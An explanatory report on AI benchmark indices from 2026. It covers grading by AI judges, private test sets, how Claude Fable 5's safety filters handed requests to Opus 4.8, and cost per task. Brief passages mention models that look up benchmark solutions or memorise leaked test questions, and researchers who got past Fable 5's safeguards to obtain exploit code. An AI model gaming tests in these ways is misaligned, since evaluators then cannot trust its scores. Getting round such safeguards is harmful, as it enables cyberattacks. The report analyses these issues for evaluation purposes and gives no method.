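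Zapier's own, stricter metric gives credit only for tasks completed in full. Shepard and Salimans reported in April 2026 that the best models scored below 10% on it. In September, GPT-6 Astra (max) scored 68.5% with Artificial Analysis' partial credit but completed only 41.6% of tasks in full. The full-completion score is probably more useful to a company that wants to run a process without supervision, because a half-finished workflow can leave mismatched records in two apps.

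Checking only the final state makes grading cheap and repeatable, and the score doesn't depend on an AI model's judgment. But the grader doesn't examine how the model got there. A model that read dozens of confidential records on its way to the right answer would lose no points unless doing so changed something in the apps.

### Expert questions, long documents and medical records

#### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

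Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions created by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The two organizations filtered the questions by testing them on models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This may have biased the selection against those models, so Artificial Analysis advises against comparing them directly with others. Artificial Analysis used the 2,158 questions without images.

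HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, 272 of which include an image. The model works without tools and gives an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. GPT-5.6 Luna then decides whether the final answer matches the official one. Models that can't accept images receive only the text, but all 1,000 questions still count towards their score. A model that failed every image question for this reason would lose up to 27 points on the test, or almost 7 on the Economics Index.

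The knowledge half of HLE-Diamond can determine which model leads on the indices' "reasoning" component. In October, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 (max) scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra (max) scored 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so Opus's lead came entirely from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% and Astra scored 50%.

#### GDP.pdf

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can answer a professional's question about a long document, such as a lease, a benefits packet, a clinical guideline or a construction plan. Working professionals in ten fields wrote the questions for Surge AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. In July 2026, the best of 17 models passed 30.7% of the questions. Scores are low partly because the test includes only questions that at least two leading models failed in a way that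 mattered.

The 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, an average of 46 each. They have 1,275 criteria in all, or almost 13 per task, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives an answer credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. This rule makes good models look worse than they might to a user. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 25% of tasks with 13 criteria.

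Surge AI and Artificial Analysis use the same questions, but their scores aren't comparable. Surge sends the original file to the developer's own document reader. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and adds page images for models that can view them, so that it compares the models and not their document readers. The two also use different AI graders.

#### MLCR-AA

MLCR-AA comes from Wisedocs, a company that works with medical records for insurance claims. The model reads a fictional patient file of roughly 25,000 to 64,000 tokens and answers questions about things like the order of events, the cause of an injury or the pattern of treatment. Artificial Analysis uses 60 private questions from the hardest two of the full benchmark's six difficulty levels.

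Three AI models judge each answer against an expert's answer and the file itself. An answer passes if at least two of them find it both complete and accurate. The best models tested rarely contradict the file but often leave something out. In the results on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, the highest accuracy is 98.9%, the highest completeness 64.8%, and the highest pass rate 43.9%.

Each model answers 60 questions three times, so its score is based on 180 answers. Claude Fable 5.2 (max) leads GPT-6 Astra (max) by 43.9% to 41.7%, a difference of four answers.

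### Coding and science tests in the Engineering Index

Terminal-Bench gives a model a computer's command line and a technical task, such as administering a system, processing data, training a model or fixing a security problem. Each of the 66 tasks has its own automatic tests, and the model gets credit for a task only if it passes all of them. The current version, 4.1, uses the same tasks as 4.0 with updated tests.

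FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The model must change a real open-source project, and the grader assesses whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. Hidden automatic tests check the code, and an AI model applies a rubric. If the change fails any check that would block its acceptance, it scores zero. Otherwise it earns partial credit. Because the projects are public, a scanner also checks whether the model looked up the solution. If it did, the attempt scores zero.

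CritPt v2 consists of 70 research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the ones that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and uses the remaining 40. The model being tested can write and run Python code but has no internet access. It submits a number, a formula or a program, which the CritPt team's server checks.

Terminal-Bench-Science uses the command-line format to test research work in the life, physical, mathematical, engineering and earth sciences. Scientists wrote and reviewed its 70 tasks, and a model has up to 1,000 steps for each. In October, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra (max) passed 63%, while most of the open-weights models it tested scored under 10%. Because of this large gap, the test is among those in the Engineering Index that most clearly separate expensive models from cheap ones.

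### Earlier components

HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science joined the general index only in October, so the July rankings used an older mix of tests. Artificial Analysis has also dropped GDPval-AA and AA-LCR from its industry indices.

GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI published for 44 occupations. In one task, according to Artificial Analysis, the model draws a stage plan for a band, with numbered inputs and outputs for the sound equipment. Unlike in AA-Briefcase, each task stands alone and the model can search the web. AI judges compare pairs of submissions with the models' names hidden, and the results become Elo ratings. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human experts' performance at 1000, so a higher rating meant that a model did better than the experts. It later tied the scale to a DeepSeek model at 1600, so a rating above 1000 no longer means that.

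AA-LCR tested reasoning over long documents with 100 questions based on about 230 company reports, legal texts, academic papers and similar sources. Each question came with about 100,000 tokens of text. GDP.pdf is a similar test, but it includes the tables, charts and page layouts that AA-LCR's plain text left out.

### Grading by AI models

AI models grade most of the work in the industry indices because human experts would be too slow and expensive. The table shows the share of each index that AI models grade, based on the current weights. GPT-5.6 Luna is the only grader for AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, so the share it grades has a separate column.

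| Index | Graded at least partly by AI | Graded by GPT-5.6 Luna alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | 90% | 60% |
| Strategy & Ops | 65% | 35% |
| Legal | 95% | 70% |
| Healthcare & Medical | 85% | 45% |
| Engineering | 65% to 80% | 50% |
| Economics | 100% | 70% |

The difficulty of the grader's job varies widely. For HLE-Diamond, it only has to decide whether two answers match, and it is instructed not to solve the problem itself. Artificial Analysis says it chose Luna as the grader by checking candidates against human judgment, but it doesn't report how often they agreed. Occasional random mistakes on such a test do little harm. If a grader mismarked 3% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones, two models with true scores of 60% and 50% would get 59.4% and 50%, which keeps them in the same order.

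A mistake that favors one model is more serious. AI judges may prefer answers written by their own model family, a tendency called self-preference. Artificial Analysis tries to limit this in AA-Briefcase by using panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single judge makes each decision, and the company balances the number of decisions among the three. It also permanently assigns each rubric check to one judge, so that an unusually strict judge affects every model equally.

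Panels reduce self-preference unevenly. The Claude and GPT judges' biases roughly cancel out when a Claude model faces a GPT model, but nothing offsets the Claude judge's bias when a Claude model faces one from Meta or Moonshot AI, which have no models on the panel. The effect is probably small. If a judge picked its own family 6 percentage points too often, the average bias across the panel would be 2 points. Between evenly matched models, that is about 14 Elo points, or 0.2 points on an index where AA-Briefcase has a weight of 30%. Artificial Analysis reported "minimal bias" when it checked a similar panel on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the indices.

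Judges can also miss errors when they don't have the source documents. In AA-Briefcase, the judge that applies the rubric gets the submission but not the source files it cites, and is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed. An invented citation in the right format could pass that check. The GDP.pdf judge doesn't get the document either. An answer that meets all the criteria can still get full credit if it adds a false claim that none of them covers. MLCR-AA avoids this problem by giving its judges the patient file and failing answers that contradict it anywhere.

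Replacing a judge improves the grading but makes old and new scores harder to compare. In August, Artificial Analysis switched to Luna as the judge for three tests, including HLE, previously graded by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In September it updated the panel that compares AA-Briefcase submissions but kept the older models that apply the rubric. As the tested models improve, those older models will increasingly grade work they couldn't have done themselves.

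Some grading errors come from the tests themselves rather than from an AI judge. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 of the 100 official answers in AA-LCR, so some models had probably lost points for correct answers. In SciCode, a coding test in the company's general index until October, the grader stopped programs after 60 seconds and failed some that were slow but correct. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the test.

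### Private test sets

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, whether or not its developer intends it. The model may then score well by remembering the answers. Artificial Analysis says it moved toward private tests to prevent this kind of gaming. Private tests made up 60% of its general index by October.

Most of the industry indices rely even more on private tests. At current weights, private tests make up 95% of Strategy & Ops, 90% of Healthcare & Medical, 80% of Finance & Accounting, 75% of Legal and 60% of Economics. Their share of Engineering is between 45% and 80%, depending on how Artificial Analysis divides the weight within the index's two pairs of coding and science tests. The public portion is mainly HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, whose full question sets anyone can download.

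Artificial Analysis can't keep the test questions completely secret, because testing a proprietary model requires sending them to servers run by the developer or one of its partners. The questions stay out of future training data only if those companies don't train on them.

Developers can also train on similar tasks without seeing the private ones. Zapier has published 600 AutomationBench tasks, 100 in each of the six business domains that the private test covers. *AssetForge* presents a method for generating practice tasks for this kind of work. It reports no overlap between its training data and the 600 public tasks, so improvement from such training wouldn't come from memorized answers. The improvement could come from real skill at office workflows or from familiarity with Zapier's simulated apps, and a private test built on the same apps can't separate the two.

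Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this by releasing a fifth AA-Briefcase project that doesn't count toward scores and a set of AA-Omniscience questions chosen to give results similar to the private ones. Readers can use these samples to judge the style and difficulty of the tests, but only Artificial Analysis and its partners can check the official answers behind most of a model's score.

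## Which models led in July 2026, and what was tested as Claude Fable 5?

Claude Fable 5 led all eight indices in July 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 (max) second in six and GPT-5.5 (xhigh) second in the other two. But the entry listed as Claude Fable 5 combined two models, because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's safety filters blocked.

### The July scores

The Decoder named the leaders of every industry index but gave only a few scores:

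| Index | First place | Best open-weights model | Other reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | – |
| Legal | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | – |
| Healthcare & Medical | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | – |
| Strategy & Ops | Claude Fable 5 (about 50) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (38) | – |
| Engineering | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 (53) | GPT-5.5 (55), Claude Sonnet 5 (55) |
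| Economics | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | – |

Fable 5's score of about 50 on Strategy & Ops comes from adding its reported 12-point lead to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 38.

The text of The Decoder's article has no July scores for Finance & Accounting, Legal, Healthcare & Medical or Economics. It also leaves out Fable 5's Engineering score, all of Opus 4.8's scores, and the names of the two indices where GPT-5.5 came second. The full results appeared only in the article's charts. Artificial Analysis's index pages no longer show the July figures because the company updates them with newer models and tests.

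GLM-5.2 was fifth in Engineering, two points behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 55. The other model ahead of it was presumably Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2's high rank fits its earlier results. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), it scored 16 points higher than its predecessor on both CritPt, the physics test, and Terminal-Bench, the command-line test.

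The Strategy & Ops result is harder to explain. GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek V4 Pro 51 to 44 on the general index but can't have scored more than 38 on Strategy & Ops. GLM-5.2 also had a much higher rating on GDPval-AA, the office-work test that the industry indices have since dropped. DeepSeek must have outscored GLM-5.2 on some other component, but the reported scores don't show which.

The general index gives a better idea of how far apart the leading models were. These are the results from mid-June, three weeks before the industry indices appeared:

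| Model | Intelligence Index | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) | 60 | 1818 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | 1638 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | 1514 to 1531 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | 1524 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | 1328 |

GPT-5.5 has a range because Artificial Analysis gave it slightly different ratings in two announcements. Fable 5's lead was clearer on office work than in the overall score. By the Elo formula, its 180-point lead over Opus 4.8 means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 74% of the time.

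Fable 5 had scored 64.9 on the general index at its release a week earlier. Its score fell to 60 because the tests changed, and its lead over GPT-5.5 stayed at about five points.

### What happens when Fable 5 blocks a request

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

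The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), they cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 doesn't answer it. What the customer gets instead depends on how they use the model:

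- **In Anthropic's own apps**, Opus 4.8 answers automatically, and the app tells the user about the switch.
- **Through the API**, the interface that other software uses to reach the model, the default is a refusal. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, the customer receives an empty answer marked "refusal", with "cyber" as the category.
- **Through the API with fallback turned on**, Opus 4.8 retries the request, and the response shows that it did. Anthropic's guide to the feature gives Opus 4.8 as the only fallback model available at the time.

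Fable 5 can also decline a request itself, without a classifier blocking it. The API marks both cases as refusals, but it identifies a classifier only when one blocked the request.

Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 at max effort with fallback turned on, and said so in the model's label. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 answered requests that would otherwise have been refused. The scores therefore describe a service that a customer could buy, but fallback was off by default, so a developer who didn't change the setting would have received refusals instead of those answers.

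The switch can also happen partway through a long task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

### Why science and medicine were affected most

Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around dangerous cybersecurity topics, where the classifiers block requests that are probably benign. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find this frustrating.

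The biology filter was also broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. The update reduced fallbacks on questions about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms, among others, so in July the filter was evidently still sending many ordinary health questions to Opus 4.8, most of them unnecessarily.

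Finance and law work rarely involves the filtered subjects, though an audit might cover a company's cybersecurity controls and a lawsuit might depend on a chemical's toxicity.

### How often Opus 4.8 answered

The fallback rates show the same divide between subjects:

| Test or setting | How often Fable 5 fell back |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, June version | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks |
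| AA-Omniscience | 9% of questions |
| GDPval-AA | 2% of tasks |
| Harvey LAB-AA | 1 task |
| Ordinary use, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |

Most of the fallbacks in the general index came from science questions. On office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback rate of only 2%. Fable 5 also fell back on just one of the 120 tasks in Harvey LAB-AA, the legal test outside the indices. Artificial Analysis reports that it met every criterion on 14.2% of those tasks, against 7.5% for both Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. That is 17 tasks against 9, so its lead in legal work didn't depend on the fallback.

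The 5% figure counts every session with at least one fallback, and a session can contain many requests. The 8% figure counts tasks, and each question in Humanity's Last Exam or AA-Omniscience is a single request. The share of individual requests that fell back in ordinary use was therefore probably well below 5%, which would make the tests even less typical of ordinary use than a comparison of the two figures implies. The 8% may also overstate the effect of fallbacks on the general index. If Artificial Analysis counted every task equally, its figure mostly reflects the thousands of short questions in those two tests, which carry a small part of the index's weight.

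Artificial Analysis didn't publish a fallback rate for each industry index, but Healthcare & Medical was probably the most affected by fallbacks of the six. AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions in six domains at the time, so a 9% fallback rate is about 540 questions. If the domains were equal in size and nearly all the fallbacks came from the health and science domains, Opus 4.8 answered about 27% of the questions in those two domains. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because some software questions would have triggered the cybersecurity filter.

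Even a rate that high would have had little effect on the Healthcare score. If Opus 4.8 was 10 percentage points less accurate than Fable 5 on the blocked questions, the fallback would lower Fable 5's knowledge score by 2.7 points and its index score by 0.7 points, at the current weight of 25%. The effect is small because Opus 4.8 was also one of the best models available.

### Scoring the model or the service

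Evaluators had to choose between testing the service, with Opus 4.8 filling in, and testing Fable 5 alone. If they tested Fable 5 alone, they could either count each refusal as a failure or exclude the blocked tasks.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, published scores both with fallback and with refusals counted as failures:

| Vals AI result | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
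|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The method barely changed the overall score, but it moved Fable 5 from near the top to 94th place on GPQA Diamond, the science test. The 38-point gap there comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

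Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separates the tasks that Fable 5 did itself from those that Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall, about two points below GPT-5.5. The safeguards reportedly affected about 35% of tasks, but that share would give an overall rate of 21.0%, so the tasks must have been counted or averaged in some other way.

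This is a useful check on the July rankings because it includes a test that Fable 5 didn't win under either method. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by a wide margin, but its lead over GPT-5.5 depended on the test.

#### Would Fable 5 have led without the fallback?

Humanity's Last Exam shows how much the choice of method can matter. Fable 5 scored 53% with fallback, and Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked questions as on the whole test, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points:

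0.09 × 46 ≈ 4.1

Fable 5 earned the other 48.9 points on the remaining 91% of questions, an accuracy of 53.7%. The fallback therefore lowered its score by less than a point compared with an unfiltered model of the same accuracy. If refusals had counted as failures, the score would have been about 49%, still three points ahead of Opus 4.8.

The general index would have been much closer. In the mid-June version, Humanity's Last Exam had a weight of 12%, so a four-point drop on it would lower Fable 5's index score by half a point. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 6%, and a drop as large as the one at Vals AI would lower the index score by 2.3 points. Together these would cut Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 from four points to about one. Refusals on the remaining tests could have erased the lead, although refusing also raises a model's non-hallucination score, which had a weight of 4%.

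Among the industry indices, the test method probably had the least effect on Finance & Accounting, Legal and Strategy & Ops. First place in Healthcare & Medical is less secure for a customer without fallback, because a refusal to answer a medical question doesn't help a clinic.

The score with fallback is still more useful for most buyers, because they can turn fallback on and can't buy Fable 5 without its filters. Researchers have a harder problem if they want to know how capable the model itself is. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score without the filters would describe a model the public can't use, while a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

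Some testers also stayed away because Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept its private questions under those terms. Artificial Analysis did test the model on private questions, including those in AA-Omniscience.

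### Withdrawal in June and return in July

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

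The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work and that the order was disproportionate. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor, but if its tests were accurate, the report showed a gap in the filter rather than a danger specific to Fable 5.

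To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Access returned worldwide on 1 July. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

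Buyers could therefore use Fable 5 when Artificial Analysis announced the industry indices on 7 July. It was available in Anthropic's apps and API, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms followed soon after 1 July, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic had planned to include it in paid subscriptions until 7 July, for up to half of each user's weekly limit, and to charge separately after that, but it extended subscribers' access through 12 July.

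The timing mattered more for the general index. When Artificial Analysis published the revised index on 16 June, it listed Fable 5 first but noted that nobody could use it, and named Opus 4.8 the best available model.

### Was the July service the one that Artificial Analysis tested?

Claude Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier than the version Artificial Analysis had tested before release. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and wouldn't answer basic biology questions.

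Some of the scores behind the July rankings may predate this change. Artificial Analysis published Fable 5's results on the revised general index while the model was off the market, so it almost certainly ran those tests before 12 June. The industry indices shared many of the same tests, so Artificial Analysis could have reused those results or run the tests again after 1 July.

If it reused them, the Coding and Engineering scores are the most likely to be too high for the service customers had in July. The effect was probably small on tasks that Opus 4.8 could also do well. It would have been larger for developers who hadn't turned on fallback, because a coding agent that receives a refusal halfway through a job may not finish it.

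## How much more did the leading model cost, and when is that worth paying?

In July 2026, an average task in the Strategy & Ops Index cost $3.48 with Claude Fable 5 and $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder. The extra $3.45 is worth paying if it saves a professional a few minutes. It is much harder to justify for a company that runs thousands of simple tasks a cheap model already does well.

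Across the six industry indices, GLM-5.2 (max) cost between $0.26 and $0.58 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) stayed under $0.04.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

Cost per task is the list price of the tokens a model uses on an average task. For each benchmark, Artificial Analysis multiplies the tokens used by their prices and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages these costs across benchmarks using the index's weights. The token prices are either the developer's own rates or the median across the companies that host the model.

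Providers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier step (caching), so the cost calculation uses several prices. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5's prices per million tokens as $10 for new input, $12.50 for new input that the provider also stores, $1 for input already stored and $50 for output. Output includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

The provider finds the stored text at varying rates, so Artificial Analysis combines each model's token counts with regular measurements of its cache use. A published cost can therefore change without a new test run.

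Rereading makes long tasks disproportionately expensive. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record at every step and rereads all of it each time. Over 50 steps it rereads about 2.5 million tokens, and over 100 steps about 9.9 million. At Fable 5's price for stored input, doubling the steps raises the cost of rereading from about $2.45 to $9.90.

### Price per token and number of tokens

Most of the cost gap between Fable 5 and V4 Pro came from the price of each token. The table shows what one task would cost with each model if both used the same token counts. The counts are invented, but at Fable 5's prices they add up to its actual cost of $3.48 per task. The prices for V4 Pro are DeepSeek's own.

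| Tokens (invented) | Fable 5, price per million | Fable 5, cost | V4 Pro, price per million | V4 Pro, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million stored input | $1.00 | $1.20 | $0.003625 | $0.004 |
| 50,000 new input | $12.50 | $0.63 | $0.435 | $0.022 |
| 33,000 output | $50.00 | $1.65 | $0.87 | $0.029 |
| **Total** | | **$3.48** | | **$0.055** |

With this mix of tokens, Fable 5's prices alone would make it 63 times as expensive as V4 Pro. The actual cost ratio was 116, which would mean that V4 Pro also used a little over half as many tokens as Fable 5. How much of the difference comes from price and how much from token use depends on the mix, because Fable 5's prices range from 29 times V4 Pro's for new input to 276 times for stored input.

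Actual token counts from September give a similar result. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* puts Fable 5.1 (max), the successor to Fable 5, at $7.63 per task on the general index and V4 Pro (max) at $0.12, so Fable 5.1 cost 64 times as much. It used about one and a half times as many output tokens per task, and the difference in prices accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 40.

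DeepSeek's models are cheap even though they generate many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) reported that V4 Pro generated 190 million output tokens during the general index in April, among the most of any model tested, and that V4 Flash generated 240 million.

DeepSeek also set V4 Pro's low price only recently. It launched the model in April at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. In *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, Zhang reported in May that the company would keep a temporary discount. The price of stored input fell even further, to a fortieth of the launch price. At the launch prices, the task in the table would cost $0.38 with V4 Pro, and Fable 5 would be about 9 times as expensive instead of 63.

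Not every customer could get DeepSeek's price. A law firm that won't send client files to DeepSeek can use another host, but it would pay several times the July figure. The median price across hosts later in the year was $1.50 for input and $3.20 for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*.

### Longer tasks widen the gap

Every Fable 5 token cost exactly twice as much as a Claude Opus 4.8 token, so comparing the two models makes the effect of task length easier to see. On the general index in June, Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $3.25 per task for Fable 5, slightly less than double the $1.78 for Opus 4.8.

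The difference was larger on AA-Briefcase, a test built from long office projects. The software company Arize cites costs of about $31 per task for Fable 5 and $10.40 for Opus 4.8, a ratio of three. Fable 5's token prices are twice as high, so it must also have used about one and a half times as many tokens. For the extra $20.60 per task, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 231 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 79% of the time. GLM-5.2 cost about $2.40 per task.

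In late July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put Fable 5's cost on the same test at $22.30. The company didn't explain the drop, but a new measurement of cache use could account for it. Even the lower figure is far above the cost of a short question. Fable 5 answered the 2,158 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for about $2,200, or roughly $1 each.

### The break-even point

A professional who costs $60 an hour costs $1 a minute, so the extra $3.45 for Fable 5 is worth paying if it saves at least three and a half minutes per task. At $120 an hour, it only has to save about 1.7 minutes.

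To justify its extra cost, Fable 5 has to save enough time compared with V4 Pro, not just compared with using no AI. If V4 Pro cuts an hour's work to 20 minutes and Fable 5 cuts it to 18, Fable 5 saves only two more minutes. At $60 an hour, that time is worth $2, which is less than the extra cost.

For the long projects in AA-Briefcase, the same calculation, using the $31 figure, gives about 21 minutes for Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 and 29 minutes over GLM-5.2. Those thresholds may still be low, because a task with hundreds of source files can easily take a person hours, and one overlooked requirement could mean redoing a financial model.

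Fable 5's higher price looks harder to justify for high-volume work. A support department that handles 10,000 requests a month would pay $34,800 for Fable 5 and $300 for V4 Pro at the July averages. Fable 5 would have to save staff 575 more hours a month than V4 Pro to recover the difference. If V4 Pro already answers most requests correctly, staff may not have that many hours left to save.

### Why 12 points don't mean 12% fewer failures

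The 12-point lead can't be used directly in this calculation because an index score isn't a success rate. If the lead did mean a failure rate 12 percentage points lower, and fixing a failed task took 30 minutes, the model would save an average of 3.6 minutes per task, just enough to justify the extra $3.45.

The Strategy & Ops Index averages several different kinds of score. At the current weights in Artificial Analysis' methodology, a model could lead by 12 points like this:

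- A lead of 400 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 6 points.
- Completing 10 percentage points more of the objectives in AutomationBench-AA, the test of routine work in business apps, adds 3.5 points.
- Answering 10 percentage points more of the business questions correctly adds 2.5 points.

The first is a preference between two submissions, the second gives credit for unfinished tasks, and the third tests recall. None of them measures how often a company would have to redo the work.

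Models with the same index score can also have different success rates. GPT-6 Astra (max) and Claude Fable 5.1 (max) both scored 53 on the general index in September. But Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.1 completed 32.1% of the AutomationBench-AA workflows in full, while Astra completed 41.6%.

A buyer would have to run both models on a sample of the company's own tasks and record how many results are usable, how long checking takes and how long the failures take to fix. Arize recommends measuring cost per successful task, the cost of a task divided by the success rate. This measure works well when a program can detect failures and retry the tasks, but it leaves out the cost of having people fix failures.

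Suppose V4 Pro succeeds on 70% of a company's tasks and Fable 5 on 82%:

| | V4 Pro | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per successful task | $0.04 | $4.24 |
| Average cost with $20 per repair | $6.03 | $7.08 |
| Average cost with $30 per repair | $9.03 | $8.88 |

By Arize's measure, V4 Pro costs about one-hundredth as much as Fable 5. When the cost of repairing failures is included, the two models cost nearly the same, and Fable 5 is cheaper if each failure costs more than about $29. Failures that nobody notices can cost far more than a repair, for example if one leads a pharmacy to hand out the wrong dose.

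The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. Fable 5 cost $31 per AA-Briefcase task and passed every check on 3% of tasks, so each success cost about $1,000 if only those tasks count. Many of the other submissions were probably still useful as drafts.

### Ways to pay less

#### Lower effort settings

Reducing the effort setting is the simplest way to save money, and it has the clearest measurements. The table shows results from September, with costs and times for the general index.

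| Model and setting | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Intelligence Index | Strategy & Ops | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | $7.63 | 12.6 | 53 | 60 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | $5.98 | 11.3 | 53 | 58 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | $3.91 | 7.8 | 51 | 56 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (medium) | $2.98 | 5.6 | 49 | 54 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (low) | $2.37 | 4.7 | 47 | 52 | 54 |
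| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | $0.12 | 6.6 | 31 | 40 | 34 |

Reducing Fable 5.1's effort from max to xhigh saved 22% and made no difference to the Legal score. Reducing it from max to low saved 69% but lowered the Legal score by 7 points and the Strategy & Ops score by 8. Even at low effort, Fable 5.1 was 12 points ahead of V4 Pro on Strategy & Ops, for about 20 times the cost.

Lowering the effort setting reduces scores more on harder tests. In the October version of the general index, the low setting scored 38 and xhigh scored 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Max, the most expensive setting, scored 49, which was no improvement over xhigh.

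#### Another strong model

Buyers could soon get a model as good as Fable 5 at a lower price. On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which costs half as much per token. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that the new model scored 61 points on the general index at $2.03 per task, while Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75. The saving was larger on AA-Briefcase, where Opus 5 at high effort cost $10.41, less than half as much as Fable 5, and scored 32 Elo points higher.

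Coding results were similar. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task on CursorBench, a test from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. The article adds that Fable 5 could still be worth the higher price because it recalls facts better and hallucinates less. Those strengths matter more when the model has to recall case law from memory than when the user provides all the documents.

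Which model a buyer chooses matters just as much among the cheaper ones. In September, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra (max) both scored 42 on the general index, but GLM cost $0.25 per task and Terra $1.40.

#### Sending easy tasks to a cheap model

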